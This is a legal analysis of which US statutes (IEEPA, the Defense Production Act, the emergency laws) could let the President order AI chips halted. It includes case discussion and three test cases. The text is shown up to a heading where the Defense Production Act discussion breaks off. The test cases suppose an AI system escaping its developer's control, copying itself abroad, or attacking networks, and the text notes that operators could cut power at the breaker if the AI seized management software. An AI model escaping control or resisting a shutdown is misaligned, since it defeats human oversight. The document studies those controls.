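# United States Legal Authority to Order an Emergency Halt of AI Chips

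## What a halt order would require, and why the President needs a statute

An emergency halt of AI chips, or halt order, is a government order that makes specified AI chips stop computing. The idea appeals to people who worry about losing control of an AI system, or about a hostile state using one, because large AI systems depend on specialized chips, most of which sit in big data centers that can be located. No US statute in force explicitly authorizes the government to switch off those chips, so a President would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The main candidates are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions; the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense; the export control laws; and section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which grants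 emergency powers over communications. Some members of Congress want to fill this gap. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a full shutdown.

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the calculations needed to train and run AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit). Nvidia and AMD, the best-known vendors, design and sell these chips, and other companies, called operators, run the data centers that hold them. Training a large model can take thousands of linked accelerators running for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and anyone with suitable chips and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run a copy.

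### Who can stop a chip today

The operator has the most direct control. Its staff can cancel a job, close a customer's account, shut down the servers, or open a breaker to cut power to a row of racks. They manage the chips through several layers of software. Nvidia's products, according to TechSpot, include a tool that diagnoses individual machines, a platform that schedules AI jobs, and a newer service that monitors the whole fleet. Canceling a job through the scheduler takes minutes at most and does no damage, because the chips sit idle until they receive other work. If an intruder or the AI system itself has gained access to the management software, staff can still cut the power at the breaker. A cloud company that rents out its chips can do all this without its customer's help.

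The vendor has limited power to halt the chips. It writes the firmware (the low-level software that starts and governs the chip) and the drivers (the software through which the rest of the computer uses it), and it licenses some of the management tools. It can withhold an update, end technical support or refuse to renew a license. A lapsed license can disable the software that depends on it, but operators can do much AI work with software that needs no paid license. New firmware ordinarily takes effect only when someone at the data center installs it, and an operator determined to keep computing will not install an update that stops the machine.

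A network carrier can cut the data links to a data center. This would end an attack that an AI system was conducting over the internet and lock out remote customers, but the chips would keep running, so a training run whose data was already in the building would continue. The electricity supplier can stop everything, though rarely at once, because data centers have backup batteries and generators and some AI sites produce their own power. Cutting the power would also shut down every other customer's machines in the building.

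### Whether anyone can disable a chip remotely

Remote disablement means stopping a chip from a distance through its firmware, software license or management system. Operators routinely do this when they shut down servers over the network. The dispute is over whether a vendor can do it to a chip it has already sold.

That dispute became public in the summer of 2025. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator met with Nvidia about its H20 chip and announced that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It argued partly that hackers could learn to use a switch built for the vendor, and cited the Clipper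 Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the customer installs and controls, such as the feature that wipes a lost phone. Neither side's statement is conclusive, since the quoted passage does not name the regulator's experts and Nvidia had foreign sales to protect. Still, Nvidia's denial is specific and categorical, and the company has since repeated it.

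Nvidia can now collect more information about its chips. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring service that customers could choose to install, and again denied that its GPUs contained kill switches or tracking hardware. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* (2025) described the service as "read-only", meaning that the machines send data such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud but Nvidia cannot control them through the service. When the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available, Nvidia explained that it also uses cryptography to check the integrity of each GPU.

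On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a wider compliance program that made part of the scheme mandatory. "Neoclouds" (cloud companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, uses the records in its audits (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small part of an installed base of millions.

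None of this gives Nvidia an off switch. For now, remotely disabling a chip in use depends on whoever controls the servers around it. But a vendor that can require a class of customers to run monitoring software could, in principle, require them to run other software too, which weakens one practical objection to an off switch.

### Three kinds of order

A government that wants chips to stop could therefore ask for quite different things, and the differences matter both to engineers and to judges.

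In the simplest kind of halt order, the government tells a chip's operator, or the customer whose job is running, to stop using the chip. The recipient needs no special technology and can comply within minutes. Legally, the order is a prohibition, the form that sanctions and export controls usually take. It works only if the recipient obeys or the government can send people to the building where the chip is.

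The government could instead order a company to stop chips that someone else is using, by means the company already has. A cloud company might have to suspend a customer's account, a utility to disconnect a site, or a vendor to revoke a license. Compliance can be nearly as fast. But the company may have done nothing wrong and may have a contractual duty to its customer to keep the service running. A statute that lets the President forbid a transaction does not obviously let the President order a company to act against its own customer, and much of the argument over particular statutes is about whether they allow this.

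The most demanding order would require a company to build a halt mechanism that does not yet exist. The closest real example is the effort to make chips verify their location, which the proposed Chip Security Act would require. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) explains the leading method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. This method does not need a kill switch. Researchers quoted in the article thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the 100 to 500 servers needed might cost about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, per year. One estimate put the rollout at as little as six months, whereas major changes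 to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called even the more modest tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him in private technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and is promoting the bill, so his account is weak evidence on its own, though it agrees with the independent estimates. A remote off switch would be harder to build than a location check because it would have to work against an operator trying to keep the chip running. On any of these timetables, an order to build one could prepare for a future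 emergency but could not end one already under way.

### Why an emergency is not enough

An order of any kind binds a private company only if the official who signs it has legal power to issue it. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, but the court of appeals suspended that ruling the same day. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled for the companies, six to three.

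Justice Hugo Black wrote in the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Two existing laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but it conceded that it had not met them. One was a section of the DPA, whose procedure the government called too "cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It relied instead on the President's executive power, his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and his role as Commander in Chief. Black rejected all three arguments. He wrote that keeping labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not military authorities.

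Truman wanted to keep factories running, while a halt order would stop machines, but the legal problem is the same because in both cases the President directs how private owners use their property. An official facing a dangerous AI system may well find the procedures in the available statutes too slow, as Truman did, but under *Youngstown* that does not allow the President to bypass them.

Later courts have leaned less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson. FindLaw's *Implied Executive Powers* cites two constitutional scholars, Michael Stokes Paulsen and Luke Paulsen, for the view that the Supreme Court has invoked it in every significant decision on the balance between the President and Congress. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has done:

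1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its maximum, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
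3. Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its "lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the act only by finding that the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already covered the taking of industrial property with three statutes. Each set its own conditions, and Truman had followed none of the three.

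A government lawyer defending a halt order without a statute would try to place it in Jackson's twilight zone. Congress has never passed a law on halting AI chips, and the lawyer would argue that this silence leaves the President room to act in a crisis. The lawyer could add that Jackson was writing about a lawful strike, and that an AI system attacking power grids looks more like an invasion than a wage dispute. Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude in using force against the outside world. He would not give the President such latitude to turn the command power inward over "a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor," but he treated rebellion as a separate case.

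The reply is that Congress has legislated at length on how the government may direct industry in an emergency, and a judge could conclude that Congress meant to allow nothing more. Black also counted it against Truman that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. If Congress voted down a power to shut AI systems off, a President who claimed it anyway would be in a similar position. Jackson addressed the plea of necessity directly, writing that the framers "knew what emergencies were" and that, apart from the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court), they made no express provision for extraordinary powers in a crisis. He pointed to Germany's Weimar constitution, whose emergency clause presidents invoked on more than 250 occasions in 13 years before Hitler used it to end civil liberties for good. The reply seems the stronger argument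 for chips inside the United States, but less clearly so for action abroad, where the President's military and foreign-affairs powers carry more weight.

A halt order with a weak legal basis could still take effect while courts reviewed it. Truman's order stayed in force for nearly eight weeks because the court of appeals had suspended the district judge's ruling. But a President who wanted a halt order to survive in court would want a statute behind it, and legal writers have doubted that existing statutes reach far. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the research group LawAI, concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips and models, although it found the DPA, export controls and IEEPA promising for parts of the task. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether the President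 could make AI companies submit new models for government vetting. They quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act and thought the DPA an unlikely basis.

Both works concern standing programs of oversight, though. A halt order lasting a few days would be much briefer but also much harsher, and it could fit better under statutes that Congress wrote for emergencies.

### Declaring and ending a national emergency

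Truman had proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950, and his steel order cited it. The proclamation did not make the order lawful, because declaring an emergency gives the President only the powers that statutes attach to it. Congress built that principle into the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which governs how a President activates the emergency powers in other laws.

To declare an emergency, the President issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Officials may not use emergency powers until the President names the provisions of law they will act under, either in the proclamation or in an executive order. None of these steps needs to take more than a few hours. The Act does not define an emergency or require a particular finding, so any such test has to come from the statute that the President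 invokes. IEEPA, for example, requires a declaration and adds its own conditions, whereas the DPA's main powers and the export control laws can be used without one.

Ending an emergency against the President's will is much slower. An emergency ends when the President proclaims it over or when Congress enacts a joint resolution, which the President can veto. It also lapses on its anniversary unless, within the preceding ninety days, the President publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Each house must meet at least every six months to consider a vote on termination. Under the Act, once a member introduces a resolution, the committee has fifteen days to report it and the full house has three more days to vote. The other house then follows the same timetable. The process could therefore take five weeks, or longer if the two versions differed and needed a conference,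 and either house can vote to relax its deadlines. Penalties incurred during the emergency survive its termination. A halt of a few days would be over before Congress could end the emergency behind it, so any early check would have to come from the courts.

### Three test cases

The statute that could support a halt order depends on who controls the AI system, who owns the chips and where the chips are. The following cases vary those facts.

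In Case A, a foreign company or government rents accelerators in the United States from an American cloud operator and uses them to run an AI system that threatens serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks. The chips and the building are also American, but the customer and the AI system's foreign controllers may never enter the country.

In Case B, a US company's model is out of control on chips in the United States. The company built the model, owns the chips and runs the data center, and no foreign person is involved. The company may be unable to stop the model, or it may deny that anything is wrong and refuse to stop it.

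Case C is a copy of an AI model running abroad on US-made chips, here meaning chips that an American vendor designed and sold. A foreign operator owns the chips and keeps them in its own country, and it may have bought them lawfully or through smugglers. The copy may be stolen, or the model may have copied itself out of its developer's systems. The vendor may be the only American company still connected to the hardware.

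## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA lets the President respond to a threat from abroad by forbidding the use of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Congress passed it in 1977 to rein in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which it had widened during the 1930s until a President could use it in peacetime and over purely domestic business. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited the 1917 act to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved the closure three days later. The bank holiday is probably the closest American precedent for a nationwide emergency halt of an industry, but IEEPA does not include the power over purely domestic business. The remaining power is still large, and Presidents had invoked it in 69 national emergencies by January 2024, 39 of which were still in force, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers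 Act*, a report written for Congress (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024).

### A threat from abroad and a declared emergency

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, the President may use the Act's powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to U.S. national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." Congress defined neither "unusual" nor "extraordinary," and Presidents have interpreted both words broadly.

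The geographic condition is harder to interpret broadly. It depends on where the threat comes from, regardless of who is harmed. A foreign government that runs a dangerous AI system on servers in Virginia is a foreign threat, even though every chip is American. The threat is domestic if an American company trains a model in Virginia and loses control of it there, even if the model then attacks Canada.

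The President may use the powers only against the threat that the declaration covers, and a new threat requires a new declaration. A halt order could therefore go out sooner if an existing emergency covered the threat. Two come close. President Barack Obama declared the first in Executive Order 13694 of April 1, 2015. It concerns malicious cyber activity that originates abroad or that people abroad direct, and it allows the Treasury to freeze the property of those responsible. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied on the same emergency to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, as *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains. President Donald Trump declared the second in Executive Order 13873 of May 2019. It concerns information and communications technology from suppliers that foreign adversaries own, control or direct. The 2015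 emergency would cover a foreign-run AI system that breaks into computer networks, but the President would need a new declaration for one that helps terrorists design a pathogen.

The act also requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately after using the powers. Neither duty delays an order, because the President can skip the consultation in an urgent case and the report comes afterward. But the report must explain why the threat is extraordinary and foreign, and opponents can compare the President's explanation with the evidence.

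### What the President can order

Section 1702, titled *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code, lets the President investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a range of acts involving property, including holding, withholding, using, transferring or importing it, dealing in it, and exercising any right with respect to it. The President may also block property during an investigation. For any use of these powers, a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, and either the person receiving the order or the property itself must be subject to US jurisdiction.

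Combining "prohibit" with "use" gives the simplest kind of halt order, a command to stop using the chips, almost word for word.

The words "direct and compel" support the harder order, in which a company must act against its own customer. The President may compel the "withholding" of property and the exercise of "any right, power, or privilege" over it. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend an account for security reasons, so the President could compel the provider to use that right. The settlement of the Iran hostage crisis is a good precedent. In January 1981 President Jimmy Carter ordered American banks that held Iranian assets to transfer them to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Supreme Court upheld the transfer that year in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. The banks had done nothing wrong, but they held assets in which a foreign government had an interest. A cloud company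 with a dangerous foreign customer is in the same position.

An order to build a new halt mechanism is much harder to fit into the statute's list of powers. Writing new firmware is not a use, a transfer or a withholding of a foreigner's property, and "dealing in" property ordinarily means trading in it. The President could pursue the goal indirectly by prohibiting sales of AI chips to foreign buyers and licensing only sales of chips with an off switch. That would affect future sales to foreigners but would not change chips already in data centers.

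Speed is one of IEEPA's advantages. The President can act by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise," so a signed order is enough. The power to block property during an investigation, which Congress added in 2001, allows officials to freeze an account before they have determined who controls it. Courts have generally accepted that the Treasury need not warn the target first, because the target could then move its assets. A company that disobeys risks a civil penalty of $250,000 (which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violators face fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The act also shields anyone who complies in good faith from liability, which may matter more than the penalties to a cloud company whose customer threatens to sue.

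In 2001, Congress gave the President the power to confiscate the property of foreigners who planned or aided armed hostilities or an attack against the United States. President George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in American banks. The law does not specify whether an AI-run assault on the power grid would count as an attack. If it did, the government could take ownership of chips in the United States that belonged to the foreign attackers and switch them off itself. It could not take chips that the attackers had only rented from an American company.

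### How much foreign interest is enough

The statute covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest," which the Treasury's sanctions regulations define to include indirect interests of every kind. The regulations also count contracts and services as property. A foreign customer who rents accelerators from an American cloud company therefore has an interest in the rental contract, and in the data and model weights it stores on the company's servers, although it owns no chips. The President can forbid the company to perform that contract. The customer's interest does not extend to chips in the same building that the company rents to others, such as an American hospital, so an order to shut down the whole building would need some other justification.

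The Act applies most clearly to chips that a foreign company owns outright. Putting the chips in the name of an American subsidiary or a friendly American organization would probably not protect them. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity held legal title to the assets, but the court considered who stood to benefit from them, and those people were largely abroad.

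Foreign investment in an AI developer is a weaker basis for using the Act. A shareholder owns part of a company but has no direct claim on its machines. The Treasury draws a similar distinction when it sanctions a person, automatically treating a company as blocked only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. That practice does not set the outer limit of the statute, and the government could argue that a 5 percent stake is an indirect interest. But an American AI developer would have a strong argument that a Norwegian pension fund's investment does not make the developer's data center foreign property.

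Data center companies often borrow against their GPUs, and a foreign bank with a lien on the chips has a property right in the chips themselves, which a shareholder lacks. Read literally, the act therefore covers many data centers that Americans own and run. Casey and colleagues observe that few major transactions today lack a foreign interest, and they quote the view that the exclusion of purely domestic transactions has become "a limitation without substance."

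Judges have good reasons not to read section 1702 so literally that any foreign lien would be enough. Section 1701 allows the President to use the powers only to deal with the foreign threat, and a bank's lien usually has nothing to do with that threat. The limits also help keep the act constitutional. Defendants have argued that IEEPA hands lawmaking power to the President, and appeals courts have rejected the argument partly because the act constrains presidential discretion, as the appeals court in New York did in *United States v. Dhafir* (2006). If any foreign lien were enough, those constraints would have little effect. A court would probably look for some connection between the foreigner's interest and the threat, even though section 1702 does not expressly require one.

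A model that has copied itself onto rented chips poses a legal difficulty because the copy may have no owner. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the Treasury could not sanction certain self-executing cryptocurrency programs. The court reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own or control them. A halt order could avoid this problem by naming the chips and the rental account instead of the model.

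### The TikTok, WeChat and Kaspersky orders

Section 1702 also bars the President from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after officials had seized magazines arriving from embargoed countries, and extended it to newer media in 1994.

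These exceptions defeated the most ambitious attempt to use IEEPA against software. On August 6, 2020, President Trump invoked the 2019 technology emergency and ordered the Commerce Department to identify which transactions to prohibit with the Chinese owners of TikTok, a video app, and WeChat, a messaging and payment app. The department's TikTok list, published on September 18, barred American companies from distributing or updating the app from September 27 and, from November 12, from providing internet hosting, content delivery or network connections that kept it working. The hosting ban is the nearest precedent for a halt order on rented chips because it would have made American companies switch off a foreign-controlled service running on their machines.

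None of the TikTok prohibitions took effect. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to start. On October 30, in *Marland v. Trump*, a Pennsylvania judge blocked all the prohibitions at the request of TikTok users. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. The judge held that the prohibitions indirectly regulated informational materials, because they would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with one another and with hundreds of millions of people abroad. On December 7, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the D.C. court extended its injunction to the remaining prohibitions, including the one on hosting. The Commerce Department had also failed to consider obvious alternatives to a ban, according to the law firm Wiley's *Another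 Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*. *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) describes the protection for informational materials as shielding communication and information from sanctions in general.

WeChat's users won on a different ground. A federal judge in California found that the ban probably violated the First Amendment because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. The judge thought the government could have protected its interests with narrower measures, such as banning WeChat from government devices.

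All three courts ruled at a preliminary stage. The appeals ended after President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, so no appeals court decided whether the judges were right. Still, the judges agreed that the government could not shut down a communications platform by directing its order at the companies that served it.

The Commerce Department was more successful in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June it banned Kaspersky from selling its security software in the United States, using the technology supply-chain rules it had issued under the 2019 emergency. New sales had to stop on July 20 and updates on September 29. Kaspersky announced in July that it would close its American business. The order did not run into the exceptions as the TikTok ban had, because antivirus software protects a computer and does not carry personal communications.

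The order was mild for a halt. The department let Americans keep using the software they had but cut off updates, so the product would become useless over time. It issued the order after an investigation that had begun long before. The supply-chain rules suit a government that has months to remove a foreign supplier, but a President who needed to halt chips the same day would use IEEPA directly.

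### Whether the exceptions protect AI services and model weights

An AI service that answers questions for the public resembles TikTok in some respects. Its text and images look like the publications and artworks that the statute lists, and its users may be in different countries. If the President ordered American cloud companies to stop hosting a popular Chinese chatbot, its users could cite *Marland* to argue that the order effectively cut off the import and export of information.

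The government would have a stronger argument than it had in the 2020 TikTok cases. Treasury regulations limit the exception for informational materials to those already finished at the time of the transaction, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that reading in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011). The defendant had marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian companies, and the court treated the program, which worked dynamically, as outside the exception. Unlike a TikTok video, a chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it and the chips compute it. On this reasoning, renting out computing power to an AI system is a service, even if the product is text.

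The exception for personal communications is also a poor fit. Congress listed postal, telegraphic and telephonic messages, and a conversation with a machine is at best a doubtful example. The exception also covers only communications that transfer nothing of value, and a subscription fee is something of value. Judge Nichols rejected the argument that TikTok users' messages carried value merely because the platform profited from them, but those users did not pay for each exchange, whereas an AI developer's business customers often do.

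Halting an AI agent that is breaking into computer systems is even further from the purpose of the exceptions. The order would stop an attack and affect the flow of information only tangentially, and even the judge in *Marland* accepted that tangential effects are permissible. The same order would be harder to defend if the chips were also serving a million ordinary users, so it would be better for the order to name particular accounts or jobs.

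*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* treats it as unsettled whether model weights fall under the exception for informational materials, and that is still a fair description. A finished set of weights is a file that exists before the transfer and can travel on a disk or over the internet like other recorded data. But people cannot read it, and it is useful because of what it makes a computer do. A federal court in Arizona held in 2008 that software subject to export controls does not count as informational material. The law has since become less clear, because the exception's carve-out for controlled exports still cites two sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018. The uncertainty matters mainly for an order to stop a copy from leaving the country. It does not affect an order to make chips stop computing, since that order does not regulate the movement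 of the file.

### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

The leading decision on the reach of IEEPA's verbs is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 President Trump used the act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner, citing emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, which has shared its tariff power only in explicit words and with strict limits. None of the act's other eight verbs authorizes raising revenue, and Roberts described each as a way of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors who engage in foreign commerce.

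Only three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, so this part of the opinion does not bind lower courts. The doctrine requires an executive official who claims a power of vast economic or political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The government had argued that it should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He also declined to make a foreign affairs exception for tariffs.

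Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary. She counted 99 kinds of action that IEEPA authorizes by pairing its nine verbs with its eleven objects. Tariffs would be the only one that raised money, so she concluded that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to exclude them. Justice Jackson also cited the 1977 committee reports, which describe the power as one to control or freeze property in which foreigners have an interest.

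Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He considered tariffs a traditional way of regulating imports and found it odd that a President could block every import from China but not charge a one-dollar duty on any of them. He also argued that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in foreign affairs and should not start. Thomas wrote separately that Congress could constitutionally delegate the tariff power in this way.

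### Whether a halt order would survive that decision

A lawyer defending a halt order would begin with the statute's text, which includes "prohibit" and "use" but not "tariff" or "duty." A halt raises no revenue, so it is one of Kagan's other 98 actions. It also resembles how Presidents have used IEEPA since 1979, to freeze foreign property and forbid Americans to deal with its owners. The ruling leaves room for milder versions too. Kagan mentioned quotas as a proper way to regulate imports, and by analogy the President could cap the computing power a foreign customer uses instead of cutting it off. An hourly fee for computing, however, would look too much like a tax.

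The challenger would reply that the major questions doctrine also covers powers unrelated to revenue. The Court has applied it to an eviction moratorium, a vaccine mandate and limits on power plant emissions. Roberts found it telling that no President had previously used IEEPA to impose tariffs, and no President has used it to shut down computing across an industry. The Court also considers economic scale. The eviction moratorium involved nearly $50 billion, and the student loan cancellation that the Court struck down in 2023 involved $430 billion. Stopping one customer's rented cluster for a weekend would cost far less, but stopping every data center with a foreign investor or lender for several weeks might reach that scale. The government would be basing that authority on two words, "any interest," that Congress wrote decades ago.

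*Learning Resources* probably protects a narrow halt but puts a broad one at risk. If the order concerned a foreign-controlled AI system, Kagan's group could uphold it on the plain meaning of the statute's verbs, and the dissenters would likely provide three more votes, for a total of six, because they give the President extra latitude in foreign affairs. If the order concerned a domestic system with an incidental foreign lender, the dissenters would have much less reason to depart from the major questions doctrine, which Kavanaugh called an important canon. They could then join the Roberts group to make six votes against the order.

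The government may still benefit from delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, because the lower courts had suspended their own judgments. The TikTok bans never took effect, but the Commerce Department had announced them days or weeks ahead. A halt order could take effect within an hour, before anyone could challenge it in court.

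### Case A: a foreign-controlled system on rented chips

IEEPA fits Case A well because the threat and the people behind the system are foreign, those people have an interest in the rental contract, and an order can reach the American cloud operator. If the system is attacking computer networks, the Treasury could sanction the customer under the 2015 cyber emergency. Every American company would then have to stop dealing with the customer, and the operator would have to close the customer's account. Congress reinforced this route with an April 2024 law, set out in the U.S. Code section *Confronting asymmetric and malicious cyber activities*, which authorizes sanctions on foreigners responsible for major cyber activity that threatens national security. For other kinds of harm, the President would declare a new emergency and order the operator directly to stop the job.

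The law's practical weakness is that foreign users can be hard to identify. A foreign intelligence service may rent chips through a reseller or an American front company, and the operator may believe that its customer is a domestic start-up. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models for malicious cyber activity. Without such records, officials would have to rely on intelligence or on the power to block property during an investigation, which helps when they suspect a foreign interest but cannot yet prove it. If the suspicion proved wrong, the order would lose its legal basis.

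### Case B: an American company's own model

IEEPA does not authorize a halt in Case B unless the facts change. The company, the model and the chips are American, so there is neither a foreign threat nor foreign property. The President could look for a foreign connection, and a large AI company would have several, such as a foreign shareholder, a foreign bank with a lien on the chips or subscribers in other countries. These connections would at best satisfy the property requirement, because the source of the threat would still be in the United States.

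The foreign subscribers would justify a limited order. If foreign users were the source of the danger, the President could forbid the company to serve customers abroad. But the chips would keep running for everyone else, and the model would still be out of control.

The argument would be stronger if foreign hackers caused the loss of control, say by breaking in and altering the model's instructions, because the threat would then have a substantial foreign source. The property requirement would remain a problem, because breaking into a system does not give the intruder a legal interest in it. The government could argue that the hackers' practical control counts as an interest, since "any interest" is so broad, but this would be a novel reading and a court might well reject it.

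The President's constitutional powers would do little to support a halt order. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of Americans' lawsuits against Iran even though IEEPA did not authorize it. The Court relied on a long practice of settling claims with foreign governments, in which Congress had acquiesced. There is no similar practice of closing American data centers. Congress also deliberately left purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA in 1977, so a challenger could argue that the order falls in Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest.

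### Case C: a copy on American chips abroad

In Case C, the President has ample legal grounds to act because the threat and the ownership of the chips are both foreign. But an order to an operator with no presence in the United States would have no direct force, and IEEPA can bind only the Americans who still deal with that operator.

The vendor is the most useful of these. The President could forbid Nvidia or AMD from supplying updates, support or replacement parts, and could compel either company to revoke any software license it has a contractual right to revoke. Both orders fit the statute, and the informational materials exception would probably not protect firmware, which is a working part of a machine. Neither order would stop a chip that already runs without licensed software. If the vendor had a remote off switch, the words "exercising any right, power, or privilege" would support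 an order to use it, at least where the sales contract reserved that right. Nvidia denies having such a switch, and section 1702 is a weak basis for ordering a vendor to create one.

The President could also freeze the operator's assets in American banks and penalize Americans who sell it anything. These sanctions can ruin a commercial data center that depends on dollar payments and imported parts, but they take weeks or months to do so. A government-run facility or a smuggler might ignore them.

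## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act could fill the gap that IEEPA leaves in Case B, because its main powers do not require a foreign threat, foreign property, or a declared national emergency. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the government could make private companies meet military needs first. That purpose weakens it as a basis for a halt order, because a lawyer relying on the Act would have to explain how stopping machines helps get things made and delivered.

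According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Act covered seven kinds of authority, and Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. Without the requisition power, the government cannot use the Act to take over a data center and shut it down itself. It has to give orders to the owner under Title I.

### Priorities and allocations

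Title I gives the President two compulsory powers, both in 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). Under the priorities power, the President can require a company to accept a defense contract it is capable of performing and to perform that contract before its other work. Under the allocations power, the President can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the President considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense.

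These terms cover AI computing. The Act defines materials to include manufactured products and their components, which covers chips. A data center is a facility, and renting out computing time is a service. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a different part of the Act, the information-gathering power in Title VII, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that this precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all.

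The Act also defines "national defense" broadly. The term covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and related activities, as well as "critical infrastructure protection and restoration." An order that stopped an AI system from attacking the power grid would therefore promote national defense under the Act. A model that has escaped its developer's control but has not yet harmed anything is a harder case, though "homeland security" may be broad enough to cover it.

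### Whether an allocation can be an order to stop

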